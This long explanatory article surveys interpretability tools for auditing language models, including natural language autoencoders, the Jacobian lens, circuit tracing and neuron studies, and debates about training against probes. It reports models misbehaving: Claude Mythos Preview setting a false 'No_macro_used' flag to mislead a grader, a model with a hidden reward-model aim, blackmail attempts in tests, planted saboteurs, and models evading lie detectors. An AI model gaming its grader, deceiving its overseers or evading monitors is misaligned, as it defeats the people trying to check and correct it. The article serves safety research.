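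The measure therefore seems to rise with the model's suspicion that it is being tested, but its absolute level means little. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail someone, the figure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly wrote that it was being tested, apparently because the 50 random tokens often missed the relevant passage. The researchers could not describe every token because the method becomes impractical on transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

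### A second attempt at the planted aim

Anthropic then tested the model that Marks and colleagues had trained again. This time an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated it, and the researchers trained the natural language autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents. With the autoencoder but no access to the training data, the agent found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

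In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and then found a description of this as an example of a known bias in reward models. Sparse autoencoders gave the agent less information because they had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected the chocolate with the other habits.

The test was easier than a real audit in some ways. The researchers took activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and the choice mattered: the output of autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models. The agent was also asked to find the root cause of the model's misalignment, which implied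 that the model was misaligned. The test therefore cannot show how often the agent would report a hidden aim in a model that had none.

The agent didn't need interpretability when it could search the data from the first stage of training. It often searched for "reward model" or a similar term and found the invented documents almost immediately. But the autoencoder helped when the agent had the data from every stage, because the agent then spent most of its time on the later stages, where it expected the fault to be. The method therefore seems most useful to an auditor who lacks the training data or doesn't know where in it to look.

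### Cheating in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports a case from the model's system card in which the model was told during a training task not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. The descriptions of its activations referred to someone grading the task and presented the variable as a trick to mislead the grader, though the model wrote nothing about this in its output.

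A careful reader could have found the false label without looking inside the model. The descriptions add a motive, which matters because the script could also have been mislabelled through carelessness. But this is one example, and a verbaliser that produces false details about a text could also produce a false motive.

The researchers tested causation in a simpler case with Opus 4.6. They asked the model for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took a description of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at a single token, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random vector had less effect.

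The descriptions had evidently identified something that influenced the model's choice. But the result was fragile. Small changes to the prompt affected how often the model chose even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to work with the public version of Opus 4.6. The experiment also doesn't show that the description of Mythos Preview's motive was right.

### Words the model is ready to say

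In July 2026 Anthropic published a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change to an activation would affect the final layer's activations at that token and at later ones. They average the results over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J:

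J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

word scores = U · norm(J · h)

U is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next token, and norm is a rescaling step. The averaging picks out words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, whatever the text is about.

The main causal test used questions with an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

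The model seems to have worked out the animal first and then used it to find the answer. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping the numbers. If the pattern for "spider" already contained the number 8, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The patterns that the lens picks out account for at most a tenth of the variation in activations. So a natural language autoencoder could in principle produce a description that explains 80 per cent of the variation but leaves out the part that the model reasons with.

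When the researchers applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 as it read the blackmail test scenario, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared. They then removed the patterns for these and similar words, and the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. This fits Anthropic's earlier steering experiments on the same model. In both cases, the model still behaved well in the large majority of runs.

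For the model with the planted aim, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the aim. But the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who did not could easily have overlooked them in a list with "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

Suspicious words can also have innocent explanations. The researchers examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and found "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its answers to ordinary requests. These words already appeared strongly after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They may therefore reflect the content of those documents as well as the model's intentions.

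Another limit is that the lens can list only words that form a single token, and it does not show how they are related. An auditor who saw "user", "assistant" and "lie" in a list could not tell who was lying to whom. The lens can also miss behaviour that has become automatic. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named a French author but went on writing fluent Spanish. Harmful behaviour might be just as automatic and not depend on anything the lens can alter.

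Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### What a finding and an empty search justify

A suspicious description is a reason to investigate a model further, but usually not enough to conclude that it is misaligned. If hidden aims are rare, most such descriptions may be false alarms, like most of the warnings in the release example.

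Further evidence can make a finding much stronger. A causal test such as steering can show that a representation affects the model's behavior, though not exactly what the representation means. If the finding leads to something people can check directly, such as the badly translated examples in Opus 4.6's training data, the developer has good reason to correct the fault.

A search that finds nothing is, alone, only weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose that 5 per cent of models have a hidden aim, and that an auditor detects 13 per cent of these, about the rate in Anthropic's test, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. A model that the auditor clears still has a 4.6 per cent chance of having a hidden aim, down from 5 per cent before the search. Ten searches would detect about 75 per cent of hidden aims if each had an independent 13 per cent chance of success. They are unlikely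 to be independent, because ten searches of the wrong layer could all miss the same aim. Searching another layer or using a different method would help more. A developer that reports finding nothing should also report how often the same search detects a planted aim, and how often it wrongly reports one in a model that has none.

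## Explaining a whole model and proving it safe

Auditors who find nothing wrong with a model may have looked in the wrong place. The most ambitious hope for interpretability is to rule this out by understanding the whole model, leaving no unexplained part where a danger could have been missed. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball of OpenAI imagines developers switching off the parts of a model that produce cheating or deception, and watching the rest with a near-perfect "brain scan" while people use it. He says the field is very far from this now.

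### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is a set of parts inside a model, and the connections between them, that work together on a task. In 2025, Anthropic traced the circuit a Claude model used when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model's output, "Austin", could have come from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or from two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then finding its capital. Anthropic found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain.

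Even this small explanation is incomplete. Anthropic also found a more direct route to "Austin" alongside the two-step one. The tracing method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a few dozen words. At three hours each, a million prompts would take one person about 1,500 years of full-time work. AI agents could do much of this work faster, but people would then need a way to check the agents' explanations.

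A complete account of a model would list all its parts and describe what activates each one, what it contributes to the output, and how the parts affect one another. It would also have to predict what the model does in situations that nobody used to develop the account. For example, the Dallas circuit suggests that the model will answer "Sacramento" if the question mentions Oakland instead of Dallas, and that it will probably fail if the question mentions a town whose state it never learned.

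Some predictions are too easy to be a good test of an explanation. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes that an explanation should tell people more about what a model will do than they could learn from reading the prompt. Anyone who knows American geography can guess how a good model will answer the Dallas question. Harder tests would use jailbreaks, nonsense text or randomly generated patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. These tests matter for safety because worrying behaviour may occur only in unusual situations.

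### Nanda's doubts about high reliability

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to think that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In May 2025 he argued that neither interpretability nor black-box methods are likely to provide them for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He agreed that black-box tests have deep flaws, but said people often assume without good reason that interpretability has no equally deep ones.

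One of these flaws is that the tools make errors. Sparse autoencoders lose information, for example, and tools can also find things that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for chance. If each of 10,000 spots has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false result, about ten will appear to respond.

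According to Méloux and colleagues, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A sensible precaution is to run any method used to explain a trained model on a random network too. If the explanation of the random network looks just as good, the explanation of the trained model is probably worthless.

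Researchers also lack a ground truth to check their explanations against. Suppose one researcher thinks a feature represents French text, and another thinks it represents text with accents. Both explanations fit nearly everything in an ordinary collection of documents. To tell them apart, someone has to think of testing the feature on French typed without accents. In a large model, many features may have rival explanations like these that nobody has thought to test.

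The most serious difficulty is proving that something is absent. An investigator who finds no mechanism for deception has to consider whether one could exist in the part of the model they don't understand. Nanda asks whether ruling this out would require understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model. In a model with 32 billion weights, 0.1 per cent is 32 million weights, as many as some small language models have.

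One reader of Nanda's argument replied that if people understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could delete the other 0.1 per cent instead of having to prove it harmless. This would work if the understood part was still capable enough to be useful, for example in further safety research.

Another reader agreed in principle, but objected that researchers had so far accounted for no more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they had tried to explain. Nanda worried that the exact strength of a feature might carry information missing from its label. For example, researchers might keep a feature labelled "French" without noticing that the model treats a strength of 0.51 differently from 0.50, and so wrongly believe they understood what they were running. He also worried about what might emerge from combining many rules of thumb that make sense individually.

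Deleting even a small part would also change the model. If the reduced model chose the same next token as the original 99.9 per cent of the time, it would produce an identical 1,000-token answer only about 37 per cent of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). Many of the differences would be harmless, but tests of the original model would no longer reliably predict how the reduced one behaves.

Nanda thinks people should keep working on interpretability. He expects it to improve safeguards when used alongside other methods, especially for AI that is powerful but not yet superintelligent. He is unsure how far his pessimism applies if large numbers of capable AI systems start doing the research.

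### Gao's case for ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao, who has worked on interpretability at OpenAI, argues that researchers should still try to fully understand neural networks. He compares testing a model from the outside to finding a fault in a program by making it print messages. Each message rules out only a few possibilities, and the programmer may never question the assumption that is wrong. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state as it runs, can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Similarly, an honest model and one that is only pretending to be honest might give the same answers, but they should produce them differently.

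Gao's other main argument is about future models, which will probably differ considerably from today's. Developers who know why a safety method works, and not only that it works, have a better chance of noticing in advance that a new design removes something the method depends on. This argument does not require anyone to reach 99.9 per cent, because developers could get this kind of warning from an incomplete understanding of the right mechanism.

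He also thinks researchers can measure their progress by how simple a circuit they can find and how faithfully it reproduces the model's behaviour. Gao and his colleagues trained small models in which most of the weights were zero, so that each part had few connections. In one, they found a small circuit that decides whether a piece of Python text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuit still worked after they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task without it. These results are much stronger evidence for an explanation of the circuit than a plausible label would be. But such models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability, so companies are unlikely to build their products this way.

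Gao and Nanda disagree less than they seem to. Nanda doubts that interpretability can give a near-guarantee of safety, while Gao mostly argues that deeper understanding is worth having even without one. The larger question is how long Gao's programme would take. Amodei expected it to take 5 to 10 years to develop even a scan that reliably detects problems, which is much less than a full explanation.

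### Cammarata and the "clean" network

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary models are easier to read than people thought. Most researchers had turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders because they believed that superposition mixed unrelated concepts together in each neuron. If he is right, they can study the neurons directly, which would speed up the work and avoid the errors that come from separating those concepts.

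Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. It responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and in 2020 he and his colleagues presented it as a case of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. He now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because people can find something in common between almost any two things. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata later revised the essay to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

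Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated. Mowshowitz quotes another example from the essay, a neuron that responded to "pr", to apparently random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they turned out to be "pr" words too.

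Cammarata also ran an experiment that could have counted against his view. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained the model with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions represented broader concepts, such as cars in general where a larger version had neurons for particular kinds of car. If a lack of space forces unrelated concepts to share neurons, the smallest versions should instead have had the most sharing.

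This is good evidence about one image model, but the result may not carry over to language models. They have to represent many more rare concepts, and superposition works best when concepts are rare. For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on a count of the neurons he can interpret.

### From 1.7 to 90 per cent

The figures that drew the most attention come from two language models, GPT-2 XL and the much newer Qwen3-32B.

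| | 2023 study | Cammarata's sample | Cammarata's preliminary audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What he or others examined | 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | neuron "poles" |
| Standard | GPT-4's explanation captures over half the variation in activity | one main meaning | one main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | about 70% | roughly 90% |

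A pole is one side of a neuron, either its positive or its negative activations. Cammarata estimates that another 7 per cent or so of the poles in Qwen3-32B have two related jobs, and that only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

The 2023 standard was much stricter than the one behind the essay's newer figures, which depend much more on strong activations. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) scored each of GPT-4's explanations by using the explanation to simulate the neuron's activity. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Although the neuron responds mainly to one thing, a simulation based on the word "Titanic" would miss all the weak activity and could easily fail the 2023 test.

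GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both. Nobody has shown how much each contributed. To find out, someone could use the new tools to explain the same 500 neurons and score the explanations by the old method. The comparison with Qwen3-32B is even harder to interpret, because both the model and the unit of counting are different. Mowshowitz is therefore right that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not like for like. Cammarata also warns that the number depends on where he sets the thresholds and what he counts as one thing.

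People who responded to the essay called it anything from a major moment in scientific history to a hunch. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but thought it was too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

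Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, since they describe different things. A person could know every employee's main job at a company and still know very little about how the company decides what to make. Newsroom America also reports that Cammarata thinks some people have taken his claims too far and considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Later tests of neurons

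In November 2026, Goodfire published more systematic results from a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most of the model's neurons had either a single type of use or one that mattered far more than the others. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second use for tornadoes.

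The researchers first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero each time the model ran, which increased its loss by only 2.9 per cent. The model's performance evidently depends mostly on strong activations, which supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on them. But different neurons have the weakest activations on different inputs, so this does not mean that 92.2 per cent of the neurons are unnecessary.

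A small change in average loss is also weak evidence that a simplified model has kept rare behaviours. Suppose the original model's average loss is 2, so that a 2.9 per cent increase is 0.058. If a harmful behaviour depends on weak activations and affects one token in a million, omitting it might raise the loss on that token by 10. The average would then rise by only 0.00001, which is too little to notice, even though the simplified model lacks the behaviour an auditor was looking for.

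Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they examined. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test, since the description "European cities" would separate passages about Paris from random text even if the neuron responded only to Paris. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that, by the researchers' calculation, could be repaired. The agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, which is hard to do from a vague or mistaken description.

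These results are better evidence than the essay's estimates, because a wrong description would probably have failed the tests. But they still come from the same company, and Cammarata is one of the authors. Separate work from Anthropic, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), partly supports them. It examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, responded to two largely unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron made the model more likely to say "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

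Some evidence also suggests that circuits made of neurons are no worse than circuits made of learned features. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Arora and colleagues on how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Their neuron circuits were about as small and as faithful as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. None of this research repeats the estimates of 70 and 90 per cent, but it adds credibility to the general claim that neurons are worth studying directly.

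### What a sample of 500 neurons can rule out

A random sample of 500 neurons is large enough to estimate the share that have a common property. If 70 per cent of the sample have one main meaning, the share for the whole of GPT-2 XL is probably between 66 and 74 per cent, assuming the researchers judged each neuron correctly. At 70 per cent, about 92,000 neurons would lack a single main meaning.

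The same sample is much less useful for showing that something is absent. Suppose an auditor examines 500 random neurons and finds no faults. By a rule of thumb from drug trials, 3 divided by the sample size, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.6 per cent of all the neurons are faulty. That could still be about 1,800 of the 307,200 neurons. If the auditor would recognise only half of the faulty neurons examined, the limit doubles to about 3,700.

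A harmful mechanism might need far fewer neurons than that. If it used ten, a random sample of 500 would have a less than 2 per cent chance of including any of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, the auditor would have to examine about 80,000 neurons. If the mechanism used only one neuron, that number would rise to about 292,000, or 95 per cent of the total.

Auditors can do better than this by choosing neurons deliberately, for example those most active when the model misbehaves. But they have to see the misbehaviour first, and the hope was to find dangers that had not yet appeared. To rule those out, they would need to examine almost all of the model. AI agents may make this feasible, and auditors would then have a description of every neuron.

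### How harmless neurons can combine

Even a complete and accurate list of what each neuron does would not show that a model is safe. Nanda gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires with a neuron for socks, is part of a plan to take over the world. A more realistic example is the neuron that contributes "John". Someone who knows exactly what it does still can't tell whether the model is discussing the Bible or helping to break into an account, because that depends on which other neurons are active.

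A small invented circuit shows how a fault can arise from the connections. One neuron has an activation of 1 when the user works at a bank, and otherwise 0. A second has an activation of 1 when the user asks for code. A third adds these two numbers, subtracts 1, and sets any negative result to zero:

third = ReLU(bank + code − 1)

The third neuron is active only when someone at a bank asks for code, and it makes the model write short code without security checks. A list might describe the three neurons as "works at a bank", "request for code" and "short, simple code". These are all ordinary things for a model to represent, even though the neurons together make the model sabotage banks.

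An auditor who followed the connections between these three neurons would find the problem quickly. The difficulty is the number of possible combinations in a real model. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs. A computer that checked a million pairs a second would finish in about 13 hours, but at that rate it would need around 150 years to check every group of three. The neurons in most of these groups do not interact in any way that matters, so researchers could skip those groups if they had a reliable way to identify them. However, some behaviour depends on large groups. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong.

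Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates. He compares a network to a crossword, in which each solved clue limits the possible answers to the ones that cross it. A neuron's description has to fit the neurons that activate it and those it affects, so mistakes should become easier to spot as researchers fill in more of the map. This is plausible, and these checks may make errors much rarer. But the list also covers only the MLP parts of the model. A full account would have to include attention, which helps determine which neurons are active together.

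Partial knowledge of a model's neurons can still be enough to show that a claim of safety is false. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack, and then test it with questions on the subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined open models that had undergone this "unlearning". Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and the neurons helped show how. This conclusion required only signs that the knowledge was still there, whereas showing that a model had forgotten it would have required ruling out every other place and form in which the model could have kept it.

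## How interpretability work could itself add risk

A developer who believed that unlearning had removed a model's knowledge of cyberattacks might release the model with fewer safeguards. Shone and Dunlap exposed this kind of mistake in their work on neurons, but interpretability could also cause it if a developer searches a model for dangerous knowledge, finds none, and takes that as a reason to release it. Developers could also make their interpretability tools less reliable by training models against them, or use what they learn to build more powerful models.

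### Clean audits that change a decision

An audit can lead to a bad release only if a clean result persuades the developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back. If the developer would have released the model anyway, a clean result makes no difference, and an audit that finds a problem might prevent a mistake.

Suppose a developer releases a model only if the chance of a serious hidden problem is below 2 per cent, and before the audit the chance is 5 per cent. If the audit detects a share d of hidden problems and never raises a false alarm, then

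chance of a problem after a clean audit = 0.05 × (1 − d) / (0.05 × (1 − d) + 0.95)

A developer who believes that the audit detects 90 per cent of hidden problems will calculate a 0.5 per cent chance that the model still has one, and will release the model. If the audit really detects only 37 per cent, the chance is 3.2 per cent and the developer should have waited. The audit would have to detect at least 61 per cent to justify the release.

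Current methods may not be that good. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and trained the models not to admit it. An AI agent that could only converse with the models identified the behaviour about 37 per cent of the time, even though it could submit up to ten guesses. The best tools, which were black-box tools that had another model write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to just over 50 per cent. That would still leave a chance of about 2.5 per cent in the example. Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easier models.

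Extra evidence did not always lead to better conclusions. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools reliably revealed a hidden behaviour when tested alone but did little to help an AI agent, which used them too rarely or couldn't tell the important results from the rest. Separately, Anthropic asked AI predictors to judge whether a particular change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Predictors with a tool for reading activations did no better than one that saw only the transcript.

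An auditor could easily feel better informed than they are, especially when the tool produces fluent English. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that natural language autoencoders' descriptions get their style partly from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when researchers asked it to imagine a model's internal processing. The descriptions would therefore sound like thoughts even where they were wrong.

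Defenders of interpretability can fairly reply that any kind of audit may give false assurance. Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit, relying in this case on the models' behaviour (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who read some of the most suspicious ones correctly classified all five models within two hours. But the agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence got lost among the many other transcripts.

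Three out of three is also a small sample. A method that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would catch three in a row about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Treutlein and colleagues also did not train the models to hide what they were doing, so the result is weak evidence about whether the method would catch a model that does. Anthropic has cited its pre-release audits as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company.

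If developers published the miss rate with each clean result, readers could do the calculation above themselves. A useful report would give a separate rate for each kind of problem, rather than a single average, and name the tools the auditors used. In *AuditBench*, for example, the agent never found one group of models' hidden opposition to AI regulation by conversation alone, but found it 88 per cent of the time with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. Even separate rates would describe only planted problems.

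Six days after releasing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI added a warning that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The warning is sensible, but readers could better judge how much reassurance to take from a clean result if they had a miss rate.

### The case against training on the signal

A measurement may stop measuring what it used to when people are rewarded for scoring well on it. A landlord who is fined whenever a smoke alarm sounds can avoid the fines by preventing fires or by taking out the battery. Similarly, if training rewards a model when a probe detects nothing harmful, the model may become harmless or may just stop setting off the probe, and the probe's score would be the same either way.

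Some safety researchers conclude that developers should never train a model on what interpretability tools find in it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz calls it "the Most Forbidden Technique" and wants developers to train only on a model's final output, which would leave every other signal available for checking. Amodei advises only that developers be very hesitant, but for the same reason.

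The same worry applies to tools that describe a model's activations in words, such as natural language autoencoders. Training the autoencoder does not change the model it describes, so this training does not push the model toward activations with innocent descriptions. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding a model for such descriptions would push it that way, and suggests that customers ask developers whether they have done this.

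In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda argues that all training rewards a stand-in for what developers want, and that it isn't obvious why they may use a model's behaviour as that stand-in but not its internals. Some aims may be easier to specify using internals, such as that a model should not behave well only because it knows someone is watching. He also doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough to be worth protecting as a final test.

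One reader replied that developers who train on a model's internals may have nothing left to check, whereas those who train on behaviour can still check the internals. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and training on one may not make the others unreliable. He wants people to test this experimentally before anyone trains a leading model this way. He is more worried about developers who keep retraining the probe as the model changes, because this could eventually make the model hard to probe at all.

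He expects the work of changing a large company's training systems to delay any such use. Another reader thought the changes would take a few days. If that reader is right, companies may adopt a useful technique before anyone knows how it affects their audits.

### What the experiments found

The research organisation FAR.AI tested a cautious version of the idea in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026). The researchers used a probe to decide which answers needed a careful check, and never as a direct reward. They simulated a cheap reviewer that preferred plausible lies and an expensive one that preferred the truth but saw only the answers the probe flagged. They then trained models on the two reviewers' preferences.

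A lie that the probe missed beat a true answer 73 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a lie that the probe caught. If the probe catches a share t of lies, then

chance that a lie beats the truth = 0.73 × (1 − t) + 0.12 × t

This is about 36 per cent when t is 60 per cent and about 13 per cent when t is 99 per cent, so a better probe gives the model much less encouragement to lie.

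With a probe set to catch 99 per cent of lies, undetected lies made up 34 per cent of answers from a model with 1 billion parameters (weights) and 14 per cent from one with 405 billion. The lower rate for the larger model is encouraging, but 14 per cent is still high. If the probe had still caught 99 per cent of lies after training, undetected lies could have made up at most 1 per cent of answers, so it was evidently much less reliable on the trained models than its original score suggested. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one kind of material could raise too many false alarms on another to be practical.

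The results of more direct training are also mixed. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) concluded that training with a lie detector is safest when the detector is very accurate and the model has to stay close to an honest starting point. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, also from FAR.AI, found that training against a deception probe could produce either honest or dishonest models, depending on the conditions. It also found that a probe could become less reliable during training even when the model faced no penalty for setting it off, so keeping a signal out of training does not guarantee that it stays accurate.

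The most favourable result comes from Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which tried to make Google's open model Gemma 3 state fewer falsehoods. The researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check the claims in Gemma's answers using web searches, then trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and training rewarded high scores. These probes read a copy of the original Gemma that training could not change.

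The complete system reduced false claims by 58 per cent, as judged by Gemini rather than the probes, so Gemma had not merely learned to score well on the probes. Gemma also made about as many claims as before, so it had not simply become vaguer. The probes that supplied the reward worked as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy. But Gemini supplied both the original labels and the final verdicts, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might change the result.

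These experiments support keeping some interpretability tools out of training, because probes have failed under some conditions and nobody can yet reliably predict when they will. They don't support a permanent ban on using a model's internals in training.

### Goodfire's proposal

Goodfire wants to go much further than rewarding corrections. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, its co-founder Tom McGrath proposes using interpretability to choose what a model learns from each piece of training data. For example, a model trained on maths answers written in pirate slang will improve at maths and start talking like a pirate. McGrath wants developers to predict both changes and keep only the improvement in maths. He admits that simply blocking the "pirate" direction and naively training against a probe both fail, but says other methods have worked so far.

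A critic in the forum discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* objected that developers would have to understand every part of what the model was learning, since otherwise the training pressure would move to the parts they did not understand. Another participant was more hopeful about the general idea, though not about Goodfire. He argued that people seem to feel rewarded when they believe a distant friend is happy, so the reward depends on something inside the brain, yet compassion doesn't wear off with age. This is an interesting precedent, but nobody knows how to build the equivalent into a language model.

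McGrath suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, so that the test remains an independent check. The training tools would have to use little compute, while the testing tools could be slow and thorough. He acknowledges that many tools rest on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts and might fail together. Developers could look for this by planting the same problem in models trained with and without interpretability tools, then comparing how often the testing tools find it.

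Goodfire has a large commercial interest in the answer. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, the company announced this line of research along with a $150 million funding round that valued it at $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Customer Stories* lists "interpretable training" as a service. That interest doesn't make its experiment wrong, but a replication by researchers who have no commercial interest in the result would be more convincing.

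### Making models more powerful

Interpretability might also increase risk by helping developers build more capable models. Goodfire's stated mission is to build "safe and powerful AI", and its *On Optimism for Interpretability* predicts better methods of training, editing and running models. McGrath says the company is not trying to build superintelligence through self-improving AI, but other developers could still use its methods for that purpose.

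The gains so far look modest. The Gemma experiment is one of the best-documented cases, and most of its 58 per cent reduction in false claims came from inserting corrections into the model's answers as it wrote them. For every 100 false claims the original model made, the trained model made about 90 without corrections. The corrections themselves removed another 13, and the model was more careful after them, which removed another 35. Monitoring and correcting the untrained model in the same way removed about 31. Training did not make Gemma more capable in general. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on other standard tests hardly changed.

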